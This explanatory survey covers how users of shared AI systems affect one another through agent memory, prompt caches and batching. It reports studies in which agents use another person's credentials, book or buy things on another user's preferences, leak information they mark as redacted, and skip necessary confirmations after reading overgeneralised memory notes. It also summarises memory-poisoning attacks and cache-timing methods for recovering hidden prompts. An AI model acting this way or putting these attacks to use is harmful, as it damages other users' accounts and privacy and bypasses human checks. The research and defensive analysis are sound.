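S′ = W(S, Ana's session)

z = R(S′, Ben's request)

Ben's answer = f(Ben's request, z)

where S is the shared memory before Ana's session, W writes to it, R reads from it and f is the agent. Ana's session can affect Ben only through z, the part of the memory that the software retrieves for him. A designer can therefore protect Ben by controlling what W stores, what R returns or how the agent treats z.

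How far a note can travel depends on the store. Only Ana's own sessions read her private memory. Everyone who works on a project reads its team memory, and every user's agent reads a common pool. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, an Amazon study, also distinguish notes by agent, since a tip about one agent's habits may help everyone who uses it and nobody who uses another. They require the audience of each note e to satisfy

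audience(e) ⊆ valid(e) ∩ safe(e)

where valid(e) is the set of users and agents for whom the note holds, and safe(e) is the set it can reach without exposing private information about the person it came from. The two conditions correspond to influence and disclosure. Ana's habit of rounding costs to the nearest dollar is no secret, but it is wrong for Ben if he needs the cents. Her home address is equally true whoever reads it, and Ben still should not see it.

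### Shared memory in current products

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, keeps private preferences for each user and a shared store of facts about each repository (a project's collection of code), such as how to build the software. According to GitHub, everyone who uses Copilot Memory in a repository can benefit from its facts, but Copilot can use them only in that repository. It creates a fact only in response to someone who has permission to change the code. Each fact cites the code that supports it, and Copilot checks the citation against the current code before relying on the fact. It deletes entries that go unused for 28 days. The feature is still a preview, on by default for individual paid plans and off for organisations until an administrator enables it. In May, GitHub (2026) announced an update so that when Copilot asks permission to store a memory, it tells the user whether the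 entry will be private or visible to all contributors.

ChatGPT's equivalent is the shared project. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that the assistant can draw on anything in the project, including members' chats, uploaded files and custom instructions. Shared projects always use "project-only memory", which excludes members' personal memories and their chats outside the project. The owner can invite 5 people on a free account, 10 on Go or Plus and 100 on Pro, or can let any logged-in user with the link join. Members cannot see a list of what the project remembers. To stop ChatGPT from using a particular conversation, someone has to delete it or move it out of the project, and members can delete only the chats they own. If one of Ana's chats is misleading Ben, he will normally need her to remove it.

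Colleagues can also share projects in Claude. An organisation can share a project with a group, whose members can either view or edit it, and people lose access when they leave the group. None of these products shares one customer's notes with all other customers. Researchers have tested memory pools common to all users, but those are experimental systems.

### Contamination without an attacker

Yang and colleagues studied what happens when ordinary users leave ordinary instructions in a shared memory. They call the problem *unintentional cross-user contamination*, in which an agent reuses something that was right for one user outside its original context and makes another user's result worse.

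One paper distinguishes three types of contamination between users who share an agent's memory. Semantic contamination changes how the agent interprets a request. For example, one user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent applies this to another user who means the calendar year. Transformation contamination makes the agent process a result incorrectly. For example, a user preparing a dashboard wants only "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who asks for a patient's number of hospital visits gets "nonzero" instead of 1. Procedural contamination changes the method the agent uses.

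Suppose Ana reviews how a hospital uses its services. She asks the agent which procedures are most common and tells it to count each patient once. Ben, who orders supplies, asks the same question without that instruction.

| Procedure | Times performed | Different patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter insertion | 900 | 300 |
| Chest drain | 500 | 450 |

Ana's rule ranks chest drains first, which is correct for her. Ben needs to know that staff insert more catheters than chest drains. If the agent retrieves Ana's record and copies her code, it will tell him that chest drains are the most frequent procedure, and he has no reason to doubt it. Yang and colleagues found this error in EHRAgent with a similar rule.

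The researchers tested two kinds of shared state. The first was EHRAgent's bank of stored records, using two databases of intensive-care patients, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second was a simulated Slack workspace where the agent could see everyone's full conversation history. The researchers wrote 34 local rules and paired each with up to three later tasks on related subjects, all of which the agent could do correctly without the rule. They then ran each task with and without the earlier user's session in memory. This is close to the replay test for noninterference, but it counts only harmful changes.

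The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of runs that the earlier session contaminated. The second is the percentage still contaminated when another model cleaned each session before storing it.

| Shared state | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records, MIMIC-III | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |
| Stored records, eICU | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
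| Conversations, Slack | 83 → near 0 | 20 → near 0 | 67 → near 0 | 57 → 6 |

In eICU, almost all the failures were confident wrong answers. In MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated structure, 41% of failures produced no answer, so the user could at least see that something had gone wrong.

The overall rates of 57% to 71% measure how often a misplaced rule does damage once the agent has retrieved it, on a question close to the one the rule came from. They do not mean that most answers from a shared agent are wrong. EHRAgent's memory held only five records, one of them the earlier user's, and the agent retrieved four, so the harmful record almost always reached the next user. In a store of thousands, it would have to compete with many others. All the runs used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

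### Why cleaning the notes was not enough

The cleaning model had to keep the core request and remove personal preferences, formatting rules and local definitions. If it could not separate them, it stored nothing. This worked well in Slack because the rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so removing that sentence left the agent with no rule to follow.

An EHRAgent record also contains code, and the cleaning left rules in the code intact. In one case, a user asked for only the size of the change in a patient's breathing rate. The agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, when it should have compared the last reading with the first. The cleaning model removed the instruction to give only the size, and the remaining record looked harmless. When the next user asked how the rate had changed, without that instruction, the agent reused the code and answered 26,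 the range of all the readings.

Software could in principle find and delete a rounding rule, which usually sits in a single function call, but a counting method can shape the whole program, so there may be no single line to remove. This fits the small improvement in procedural contamination. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two databases to the difficulty of writing new code. Questions about MIMIC-III often need data from three or more tables, and the agent copied old code more often when writing its own was hard.

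Newer models have a related weakness even when they serve only one person. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, and the agents wrote notes about it. A model judged 93% of 599 such notes to be broader than the instruction. For example, "No need to check with me" about an old file became a standing rule against asking for confirmation. With these notes in memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check in 66% to 81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, compared with less than 1% without them. Better notes would solve only part of the problem, because the original transcripts, with their context intact, also raised the rate to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The study did not test shared memory, but there an agent could apply one user's permission to another user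 who never gave it.

### What users gain from each other's experience

Deployers accept these risks because sharing memory helps. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system that pools advice on how to do tasks but keeps each user's preferences private. For example, a shared entry might be an instruction to check which seat the traveller prefers, which the agent then looks up in that traveller's own memory.

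In a web navigation test with four models, ShareMem raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points compared with memory drawn only from the user's own history. It improved average success on personalised service tasks by about 1.8 points. On a coding test, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points.

The benefit of sharing depended on how much relevant experience the user's agent already had. In the web test with Qwen, one of the models, sharing added 4.1 points when users had no experience of the relevant site, 1.3 points when their own history covered about half of the tasks, and nothing when it covered nearly all. The quality of the examples also mattered. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with records of what agents had done, including mistakes, the advantage of sharing fell from 4.7 points to 0.3.

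Wang and colleagues found larger gains with more recent agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents did three rounds of practical tasks such as programming and spreadsheet work. In the last round they passed 72% of tasks without memory, 78% with notes private to each pair of user and agent, 86% with a single pool for everyone and 90% with notes sorted into the four scopes. Most of the benefit came from other people's experience. But agents that used only the single pool followed users' earlier preferences about documents 11% of the time, no more often than agents with no memory, while agents with sorted notes followed them about 90% of the time.

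### Other people's preferences

Hu and colleagues also tried sharing preferences. In this version, the agent retrieved up to ten preferences, with seven places reserved for the current user's own. Each preference from another user was labeled with its source, and the instructions described these preferences as weak hints. For the service tasks, the instructions also prohibited the agent from copying another user's exact preferences into its final actions.

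Agents sometimes applied one user's preferences to another user's task. One user's memory recorded a preference for extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent ordered it hot because another user had once ordered it that way. It then attributed the choice to the first user's own past preference. Another agent booked and paid for a business-class flight to Seoul because a different traveller liked business class. In the coding test, one agent named a function according to another programmer's convention.

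The researchers looked for such cases among failed tasks in which the agent had seen other people's preferences. They confirmed misuse in 235 of 6,809 failures on the service tasks (3.5%) and 166 of 4,904 on the coding tasks (3.4%). The rate varied greatly between models, reaching 10.7% for Gemma on coding.

These figures are shares of failures, not the chance that any one request will go wrong. A language model did the screening, and a case counted only if the model then confirmed it in all three checks. Requiring at least two confirmations instead raises the coding figure to 5.5%, and nobody measured how many cases the first screening missed. The result still matters for design because these agents used the wrong person's preference despite having the correct label and a clear instruction.

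### Passwords in a shared store

A note can also give an agent the power to act as someone else. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested this in AppWorld, a simulation with 99 users and working accounts for shopping, email and payments. They separated the risk into three steps:

Pr(harm) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(misuse | exposure) × Pr(change | misuse)

Exposure means that another user's login details enter the agent's context, misuse means that the agent uses them to act, and change means that the other user's account is altered.

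Agents were often shown other users' login details but rarely used them. When one store held 763 past logins, the five notes retrieved for a task included another user's login details for 84.7% of the apps the task required. DeepSeek's model used such details in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the login as a fact about the current user.

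In a much harder case, the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with a single login belonging to somebody else, which the memory presented as the user's. Seven models each used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 31 and altered the other person's account in 15. Since exposure was certain in this test, the formula gives 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or 43%. Some of these runs also passed the simulation's official check for success, including one in which an agent bought the correct earbuds with the other person's saved card.

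The wording of the note strongly affected misuse. Putting the owner's name in every line cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 matched runs. A tag at the end of the line helped some models but not others, and writing the wrong owner's name brought back most of the misuse. For this reason, So and colleagues want the name to come from an authenticated source. The software can identify who has logged in, whereas a model writing a summary may get the name wrong.

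### Keeping secrets and forgetting them

Some information should reach certain colleagues and not others. *GATEMEM* (2026) tests whether agents can manage this in simulated medical, office, education and household settings. It has 2,218 questions and 91 long histories, which involve about 13 people on average. Some questions come from people entitled to the answer, some come from people who aren't, and others ask about information that a user has told the agent to forget.

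The results for GPT-5.4 in the medical setting show the trade-off.

| What the model receives | Legitimate questions answered correctly | Access violations | Failures to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% |
| Similar past messages | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% |
| Similar past messages, with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| Notes kept by Mem0, a memory system | 38.1% | 28.1% | 5.6% |

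Adding access rules to the search cut violations by more than half, but it also stopped the agent from answering many people who had a right to know. The full history gave the best balance here and in most other tests, but used more tokens. In the office setting, GPT-5.4 with the full history still committed violations on 33.9% of the relevant questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, reached 69%.

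The figures somewhat overstate leaks, because a response also counts as a failure if the agent chooses the wrong kind of reply but reveals nothing. Still, many of the failures were leaks, and they were easy to miss. When a patient's relative asked whether a chart concerned dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection, one system labeled its reply as redacted but still confirmed which it was. Agents also revealed deleted information when someone asked them to confirm it with a yes or no.

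The models in these tests could often read the secret and had to decide whether to reveal it. Software that withholds the text from the model would be safer, but the rules in *GATEMEM* can be too specific for this to work. For example, a relative may be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the test results, and both may be in the same message.

### Deliberate poisoning

Researchers showed that attackers could exploit shared memory before Yang and colleagues showed that it could go wrong by accident. Yang and colleagues summarise the two studies closest to their own, both from 2025. In MINJA, an attacker who could only send ordinary queries to an agent with a shared memory bank created records that affected what the agent later did for other users. MURMUR found the same kind of effect in groups, where one member's messages influenced the agent's later work for others. Liang and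 colleagues also cite MemoryGraft (2025), which planted false experiences that an agent later imitated.

Memory poisoning can act faster than poisoning through ratings. Hillel and colleagues' attack used 200 rated examples and a round of training, while a single stored record can affect the next session that retrieves it. But memory poisoning reaches fewer people, because the record must be in a store that the victim's agent reads and match the victim's request. A filter for malicious content may catch some planted records, but it won't catch Ana's counting rule, which is harmless text from an honest user.

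### Defences

Giving each user a separate memory store is the most reliable protection. In tests by So and colleagues of 54 ways of writing to and searching a shared store of logins, between 29% and 99.6% of the required apps remained exposed. Only dividing the store by user brought the figure to zero. However, separate stores also prevent users from learning from one another. As a compromise, *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends keeping memory separate by default and having developers deliberately create named shared areas, such as a store of product knowledge for all support agents.

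Access rules work best when ordinary software enforces them before the model sees anything. *AIM* (2026) builds them into the search index, so that a search on Ben's behalf cannot return Ana's private memories. In AWS's design, if an agent asks for the wrong area by mistake, the authorisation system refuses the request. Permissions also change, for instance when an employee moves to another team. *Collaborative Memory* keeps a permanent record of which agents contributed to each piece of memory, which resources they used and when. The system can then check the piece against current permissions as well as those in force when an agent wrote it.

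But Ben may be allowed to read a note that is wrong for him. *MAP-Graph* (2026) therefore separates relevance from permission, and checks whether a note's origin allows the agent to use it for a given action. Such a system needs reliable labels, and the evidence on whether models follow labels is mixed. Naming the owner nearly eliminated the misuse of passwords, but agents in Hu and colleagues' tests followed other people's preferences despite labels. This may be because a password clearly belongs to somebody, while a preference for hot tea could suit anyone. Labels are useful as a second layer of protection, and more useful if software acts on them before retrieval.

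Limits on what agents write to shared memory can keep private material out of it. Wang and colleagues split each session into a reusable part and a protected part and gave each to a separate writer. The writer that sees the protected part can save notes only to that user's own memory. When the researchers planted private facts in users' files, at most 0.02% of checks found one where another user could read it. However, agents opened the planted files in at most about a quarter of attempts, so some of the facts may never have had a chance to leak. Users' preferences about documents turned up in other people's memory more often, in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks across the main versions of the system.

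*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) proposes storing only task settings, finished code and similar material, never conversations. This would keep out Ana's private remarks. It would do less to prevent contamination, since hidden rules survived in the code in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

An agent can check a memory when reading it only if it has something to compare the memory with. Copilot can compare a stored fact with the current code and discard the fact if the code has changed. An agent has no such reference for what Ben means by "last year", so it would have to ask him. AWS also suggests attaching a cryptographic signature to sensitive records. The signature would show if somebody had altered a record after the agent saved it, but a poisoned or misleading note saved during a normal session would also have a valid signature.

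Expiry limits how long a bad note lasts but doesn't protect the first person it harms. Copilot's 28-day period may also restart whenever Copilot validates and uses an entry, so a frequently used note could stay indefinitely. Deleting a note sooner has different effects in different products. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, an administrator who deletes a repository fact removes it for everyone, but asking the agent to forget a memory only votes it down. AWS's memory service marks outdated records as invalid but keeps their text, which helps investigators trace a poisoning attack.

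## Prompt caches and response-time leaks

When users share a prompt cache, Ben can infer from a quick reply that somebody recently sent the same opening text he did. Unlike shared memory, the cache can't put Ana's words in his context.

This is disclosure without influence. Neither user's request alters the other's answers, because the saved keys and values replace ones that the model would have computed anyway. (Caches that store whole answers are different, and can change what a user reads.)

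### Why the reply starts sooner

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write the first token of a reply. The delay is roughly

T = T₀ + c(S − m)

where S is the number of tokens in the prompt, m is the number at the start that match the cache, c is the processing time per token, and T₀ covers everything else, such as the network and the queue. Suppose that c is a tenth of a millisecond. A new prompt of 5,000 tokens adds half a second of processing, while one whose first 4,750 tokens are in the cache adds only a fortieth of a second.

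*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured this pattern in commercial services. For requests of 200 to 2,000 tokens, replies typically started several hundred milliseconds sooner when the text was cached. As requests got longer, the delay grew almost in proportion for new text but stayed about the same for cached text.

Ben can't use this to find out whether somebody asked a one-line question on its own. OpenAI, for example, caches nothing shorter than 1,024 tokens on its recent models. But coding agents put long public instructions before the user's first message, which makes the whole request long enough to cache. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 public sets of instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and every one exceeded 1,024 tokens.

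An attacker may not need to measure response times. Several providers charge less for cached tokens, so they report in each response how many of the request's tokens came from the cache. OpenAI usually charges a tenth of its normal price for these tokens. Any customer can read this count, and it has none of the noise that affects timing.

In the simplest case, Ben already has the text and learns only that somebody else is using it. Sun and colleagues point out that he could use this to confirm that a company is using a confidential set of instructions, or that a supposedly leaked prompt is genuine. Song and colleagues give the example of a law firm whose use of a document reveals its part in a merger. The signal disappears when the cache expires and doesn't show who sent the text, though Ben may be able to guess if only a few customers share the cache.

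### An audit of 17 providers

In August 2024, Song and colleagues found signs of caching in 7 of 11 commercial services, but didn't establish whether separate customers shared a cache. Gu, Li and colleagues designed a statistical audit to find out and ran it on 17 providers in September and October 2024. They reported the results in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025).

Using two accounts of their own, the researchers timed responses to random text that nobody had sent before, and to text sent from one account whose opening the other had just sent. If the provider didn't share a cache between the accounts, the two sets of response times would differ only by chance. By changing how the accounts were related, the researchers could tell whether a cache served one user, everyone in one organisation, or every customer of the provider.

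An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works.

| Reply starts within | New text | Cached text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 2% | 40% |
| 0.4 seconds | 10% | 80% |
| 0.5 seconds | 45% | 92% |
| 0.6 seconds | 80% | 97% |

The distributions overlap. Some replies to cached text are slow because the network is busy or because the request reached a machine without the saved state. Gu and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the two columns:

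D = max over t of [ F_cached(t) − F_new(t) ]

Here F(t) is the share of replies that start within time t. In the example, D is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, at 0.4 seconds. With n readings in each set, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large is about exp(−nD²), a standard approximation. The researchers used 250 readings per set, which gives a probability of about 10⁻⁵³. A gap of 30 percentage points would also have met their threshold of 10⁻⁸.

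Hundreds of readings can therefore prove that a provider shares its cache, while one fast reply may say little about one text. Suppose Ben gets a reply within 0.4 seconds, and there was a 1% chance beforehand that somebody had recently sent the text. The chance is now

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 7%

He can't simply repeat the test to be sure, because his own first request may have put the text in the cache.

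Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI and Azure did so for a model that turns text into embeddings. OpenAI's chat model, GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within an organisation. Both companies had documented this. The audit is therefore not evidence that strangers could use response times to probe one another's ChatGPT conversations.

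Response times distinguished cached from new text moderately well, mostly scoring around 0.8 on a scale where guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Accuracy was fairly stable for prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens and fell towards guessing for shorter ones. The audit could also miss a cache. DeepSeek's token counts confirmed that its cache was working, but its response times showed no significant difference.

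Gu and colleagues also concluded from the timing that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token using only the tokens before it, a design OpenAI had not made public. Only a model with this design can reuse a cached opening when the rest of the prompt is different.

The researchers notified the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. To the researchers' knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared.

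### Attempts to recover unknown text

It would be much worse if Ben could recover text he didn't already have. In principle, he could guess how a known opening continues and use the cache to check each guess. Song and colleagues did this in a laboratory, running their own copy of the serving program SGLang. They detected with 99% accuracy whether a single token was in the cache, and recovered hidden instructions with an average accuracy of 89%, using about 111 queries per recovered token.

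Gu and colleagues considered this unlikely to be a real-world threat at the time. In their laboratory attack, the attacker faced no network delay, knew what kind of prompt to expect, and could clear the cache between measurements. When the researchers tried to extract prompts from real services, they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. A wrong token also ruins every later guess, so even with a 99% chance of getting each token right, the chance of getting 100 in a row would be only 37%. Gu and colleagues did not rule out future attacks, and thought filling in the blanks of a known template might be easier.

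Song and colleagues also tested GPTCache, a program that stores whole answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. This increases the privacy risk in one respect, because Ben doesn't need to know Ana's exact words. In a simulated medical chatbot, the researchers tried to detect whether a user had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. They detected 81.4% of such questions with one attempt and 95.4% with five. But questions about the same person with a different illness caused false alarms 11.6% of the time with one attempt and 15.2% with five.

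A third experiment was closer to normal use than the SGLang one. The researchers built a document-summarising app on DeepSeek's commercial service and, as is common, sent every user's requests through the developer's single account. One simulated user then tried to tell which of 200 documents another had uploaded. Average accuracy was 89%, with false alarms for 5% of the documents that the other user had not uploaded. Gu and colleagues had found no timing difference at DeepSeek, possibly because their prompts had only 5,000 tokens, while these documents had 12,000 to 24,000. The experiment only identified documents that the observer already had.

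### Gateways that merge their customers

The document app leaked information because DeepSeek treated all the app's users as one customer. A *gateway*, a service that forwards many customers' requests to a model provider, can create the same problem on a larger scale. OpenRouter, a gateway that reports more than 10 million users, gives its customers separate accounts but by default sends their requests to the provider under its own credentials. Even if the provider keeps OpenRouter's cache separate from everyone else's, all of OpenRouter's customers can still share that cache.

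In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested this in November and December 2025 with one model each from Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI. Fahey sent each provider random 4,096-token prompts by three routes and took 250 pairs of measurements per arrangement. The table gives the results for two different accounts.

| Route | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to the provider | No sharing detected | No sharing detected | No sharing detected |
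| OpenRouter, default credentials | Cache reads in 100% of requests | Clear difference in timing | Cache reads in 4.8% of requests |
| OpenRouter, customers' own provider keys | No sharing detected | No sharing detected | No sharing detected |

The evidence for OpenAI is the weakest. Fahey counted reported cache reads as sharing only if they occurred in more than half of the requests, and for OpenAI they occurred in only 4.8%. But two accounts would not send the same 3,891 random tokens by coincidence, so even occasional reads suggest that the accounts sometimes shared a cache. Groq's results show why token counts are better evidence than timing. When one account contacted Groq directly, replies to cached text took longer on average than replies to new text (0.77 seconds versus 0.46), even though the token counts confirmed that the cache was working.

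Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey sent an invitation.

Fahey blamed the shared credentials, but customers who supply their own keys may also get a different route, capacity and schedule. Sun and colleagues therefore changed one component at a time. In tests at one unnamed provider, two users with the same credentials and the same cache label shared a cache in all five trials. Giving them different labels stopped the sharing in all five trials, and so did giving them different credentials. The samples are small, but the researchers assigned the trials at random, and all the trials of each setup gave the same result.

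They also ran five open-source gateways: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. None assigned each customer a separate provider credential by default. When two customers used the same credential, one could detect the other's cached text in all ten combinations of gateway and provider (OpenAI and Anthropic).

Isolation also depended on the path a request took. Sub2API isolated customers from each other when it sent requests through its component for Grok models, but not through its general component for OpenAI-style requests. In another test, requests passed through two gateways in a row. The first kept the customers' labels distinct, but the second replaced them with a shared one, so the customers could again detect each other's text. A gateway's name or a promise from the first company in the chain therefore doesn't prove that a cache is private.

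Sun and colleagues then looked at the 28 proprietary models that appeared in OpenRouter's daily top 50 during one week in the summer of 2026. They found sharing between accounts on at least one route for 12 models and none on the tested route for one. Eleven results were inconclusive, and four models were not tested. The 12 models accounted for 33.7% of the tokens processed by the 28, and 7.1% of all OpenRouter traffic. These percentages measure the models' popularity rather than how many users were exposed, since the researchers used a single pair of accounts and a model's requests can take several routes.

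A gateway can't easily solve this by opening an account for each customer, because it can obtain only a limited number of separate caches. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and creates additional organisations only on request. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway with more than 100 customers would have to put some in the same workspace unless it could obtain more organisations or the provider divided caches more finely.

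Sun and colleagues also used one gateway route to obtain the strongest evidence yet that someone can recover unknown text from a commercial service. They planted a sequence of eight words, each chosen from four known options, and recovered all eight from 65,536 (4⁸) possible sequences. The experiment took 258 requests, including a full repeat without the planted text to confirm that the signal came from it.

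This depended on a route that reported token counts exactly. Response times from 380 replies scored 0.518 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Two attempts with eight options per word ended early because some readings were unusable. With the same checks, choosing each of the eight words from a list of 2,048 would have taken an estimated 98,370 requests, which would be easy to notice. Sun and colleagues found no stable way to extract arbitrary text from a commercial service, so the present danger is mainly that Ben can confirm a text he already suspects.

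### Where services draw the boundary now

Providers now document narrower cache sharing than Gu and colleagues found in 2024. Google's rules are similar to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* states that Gemini's in-memory cache is separate for each project and lasts 24 hours. A later version of the page, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, adds a durable cache, which is also on by default for supported models. Sun and colleagues detected no sharing between customers in their valid tests of Gemini's automatic cache.

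Companies that run open models themselves have to decide which requests can share a cache. vLLM's *prefix caching*, the documentation for a widely used serving program, describes isolation as optional. The operator can add a *salt*, an extra value that prevents requests from sharing a cache unless their salts match. SGLang offers the same option. W&B's *prefix caching* describes a hosted service that lets customers set the salt.

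| Service | Who can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation, within one processing region |
| Claude from Anthropic, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry | One workspace |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | One organisation |
| Claude managed by Google Cloud | One organisation according to Anthropic, one project according to Google |
| Gemini on Google Cloud (in-memory cache) | One project |
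| OpenAI models on Azure | One subscription |
| vLLM and SGLang | Everyone using the same server, unless the operator adds salts |

For Claude on Google Cloud, Google tells customers on its Claude page that other projects can't use their cache, while Anthropic tells them to expect isolation only between organisations. A cautious company with several projects would plan as if those projects could share a cache.

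OpenAI also lets developers attach a key to each request to divide an organisation's cache. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues treated the key as a routing aid because OpenAI did not document it as an access control. By late November, OpenAI said in its documentation that the key separates cache reuse between groups of requests, and recommended a different key for each customer to help prevent them from probing one another's cached text. A gateway could use these keys to protect any number of customers, although "help prevent" is a weaker promise than the one OpenAI makes about separate organisations.

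### Remedies and what they cost

Gu and colleagues recommended giving each user a separate cache, which removes the leak completely. They expected this to preserve much of the benefit of caching, since two users seldom send the same long text. That was reasonable for ordinary chat in 2024, but agents now send thousands of tokens of identical instructions for every user. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests from real conversations, adding public agent instructions to the start of each. Under their assumed prices, separate caches cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a fully shared one. They can also slow a busy customer down, because fewer of its tokens are read from the cache and Anthropic's usage limits exclude only cached tokens.

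Much of that cost is avoidable. The same study tested a design in which customers share the cache for instructions the operator has verified as public, while text from the first private token onward is cached under a separate label for each customer. This raised the cost by only 1.7% to 2.5% and exposed no private tokens between customers in the replay. The operator has to treat everything else as private, including retrieved documents and memories. If it marks a customer's own instructions as public by mistake, the leak returns.

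Salts are a way to enforce such boundaries. vLLM finds cached blocks by their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from their contents. In simplified form,

h₀ = hash(salt, block₀)

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, blockᵢ)

The salt enters only the first hash, but each later hash depends on the one before. Two identical prompts with different salts therefore have different hashes throughout, and neither can use the other's cache.

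This protects Ana only if Ben can't send her salt. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a customer who copied another's cache label could again share that customer's cache wherever the gateway used the label. They prevented this in NewAPI by having the gateway compute the label from the customer's login and a secret key, overwriting whatever the customer supplied. With a real OpenAI model, the other customer's cached text was detectable in all three trials before the change and in none of the three after it. Customers could still reuse their own cached text. LiteLLM dropped the label on the path they tested, so even customers with different labels shared a cache.

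Other designs try to isolate only sensitive text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes sharing the parts of a cache that a classifier labels safe. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes another selective system, built on vLLM, and reports that the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware. Gu and colleagues had found no clear relationship with model size at one provider, so results from one service may not apply to another. *Mirage* (2026) criticises selective isolation because text marked as sensitive has to be processed again for everyone who uses it. The classifier could also miss private text and leave it shared.

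A provider could also hide the timing by delaying replies to cached text until they take as long as replies to new text. This would still save computing power, but users would lose the speed they gain from caching. *Mirage* limits this loss by keeping the cache shared and disguising the timing only when a pattern of requests looks like probing, so its protection depends on recognising the pattern. If the provider still reports cached tokens or discounts them on the bill, Ben can use that information instead of the timing.

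Making the signal coarser slows an attacker but doesn't stop them. Song and colleagues modified SGLang so that requests could share cached text only in groups of a minimum number of tokens. Raising the minimum from one to four reduced the share of tokens they recovered from 91.5% to 49% and more than doubled the number of queries per token. Rounding the reported counts has a similar effect. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, rounding counts down to a multiple of eight reduced the number of test words identified from all 192 to only 16 or 17.

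OpenAI's recent models go further by reusing cached text only up to fixed points, usually the end of a message. A guess that matches only half of Ana's message should therefore produce no cache read. OpenAI presents these points mainly as a way for developers to control costs, and nobody has published a test of how much they hinder the recovery of unknown text.

*Isonomy* (2026) proposes isolating every request from timing leaks at nearly the speed of full sharing. Until such designs are in general use, a gateway's customers can protect themselves by supplying their own provider keys. Fahey detected no sharing between accounts that did so, although these customers lose some of the gateway's convenience and favourable pricing. The keys must belong to separate organisations, or to separate workspaces where the provider isolates those, because two keys from the same one can still share a cache.

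## How other people's requests can change an answer

The wording of Ben's reply can depend slightly on how busy the server is and what its cache holds, because computers round numbers. If arithmetic were exact, a prompt cache would affect only how soon his reply starts, and the other requests in his batch would not affect its words. Some designs have larger effects, because they let one request displace another or because they give Ben an answer written for somebody else.

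### Why the order of additions matters

A computer stores most of a model's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose it keeps three and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. The result depends on where it starts:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first line, 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 twice, so neither 4 affects the result. In the second, the 4s add up to 8, which is enough to change the rounded result.

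For each token, a model computes a huge number of sums, many with thousands of terms. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, explains how other users can affect the order of the additions. A graphics processor has many cores, and a large batch provides enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial results. In the example above, a single core adding from left to right would get 1,000. If one core took the 1,000 and another added the two 4s, the total would be 1,010.

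The operations that a language model normally uses to produce text give identical results whenever the whole batch is identical. For this reason, Thinking Machines rejects the explanation many engineers had given, that results vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order. Ben's results vary because he can't control how many other people are using the service.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

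A model gives every possible next token a score. The scores determine how likely token A is compared with token B:

p(A) / p(B) = exp(score of A − score of B)

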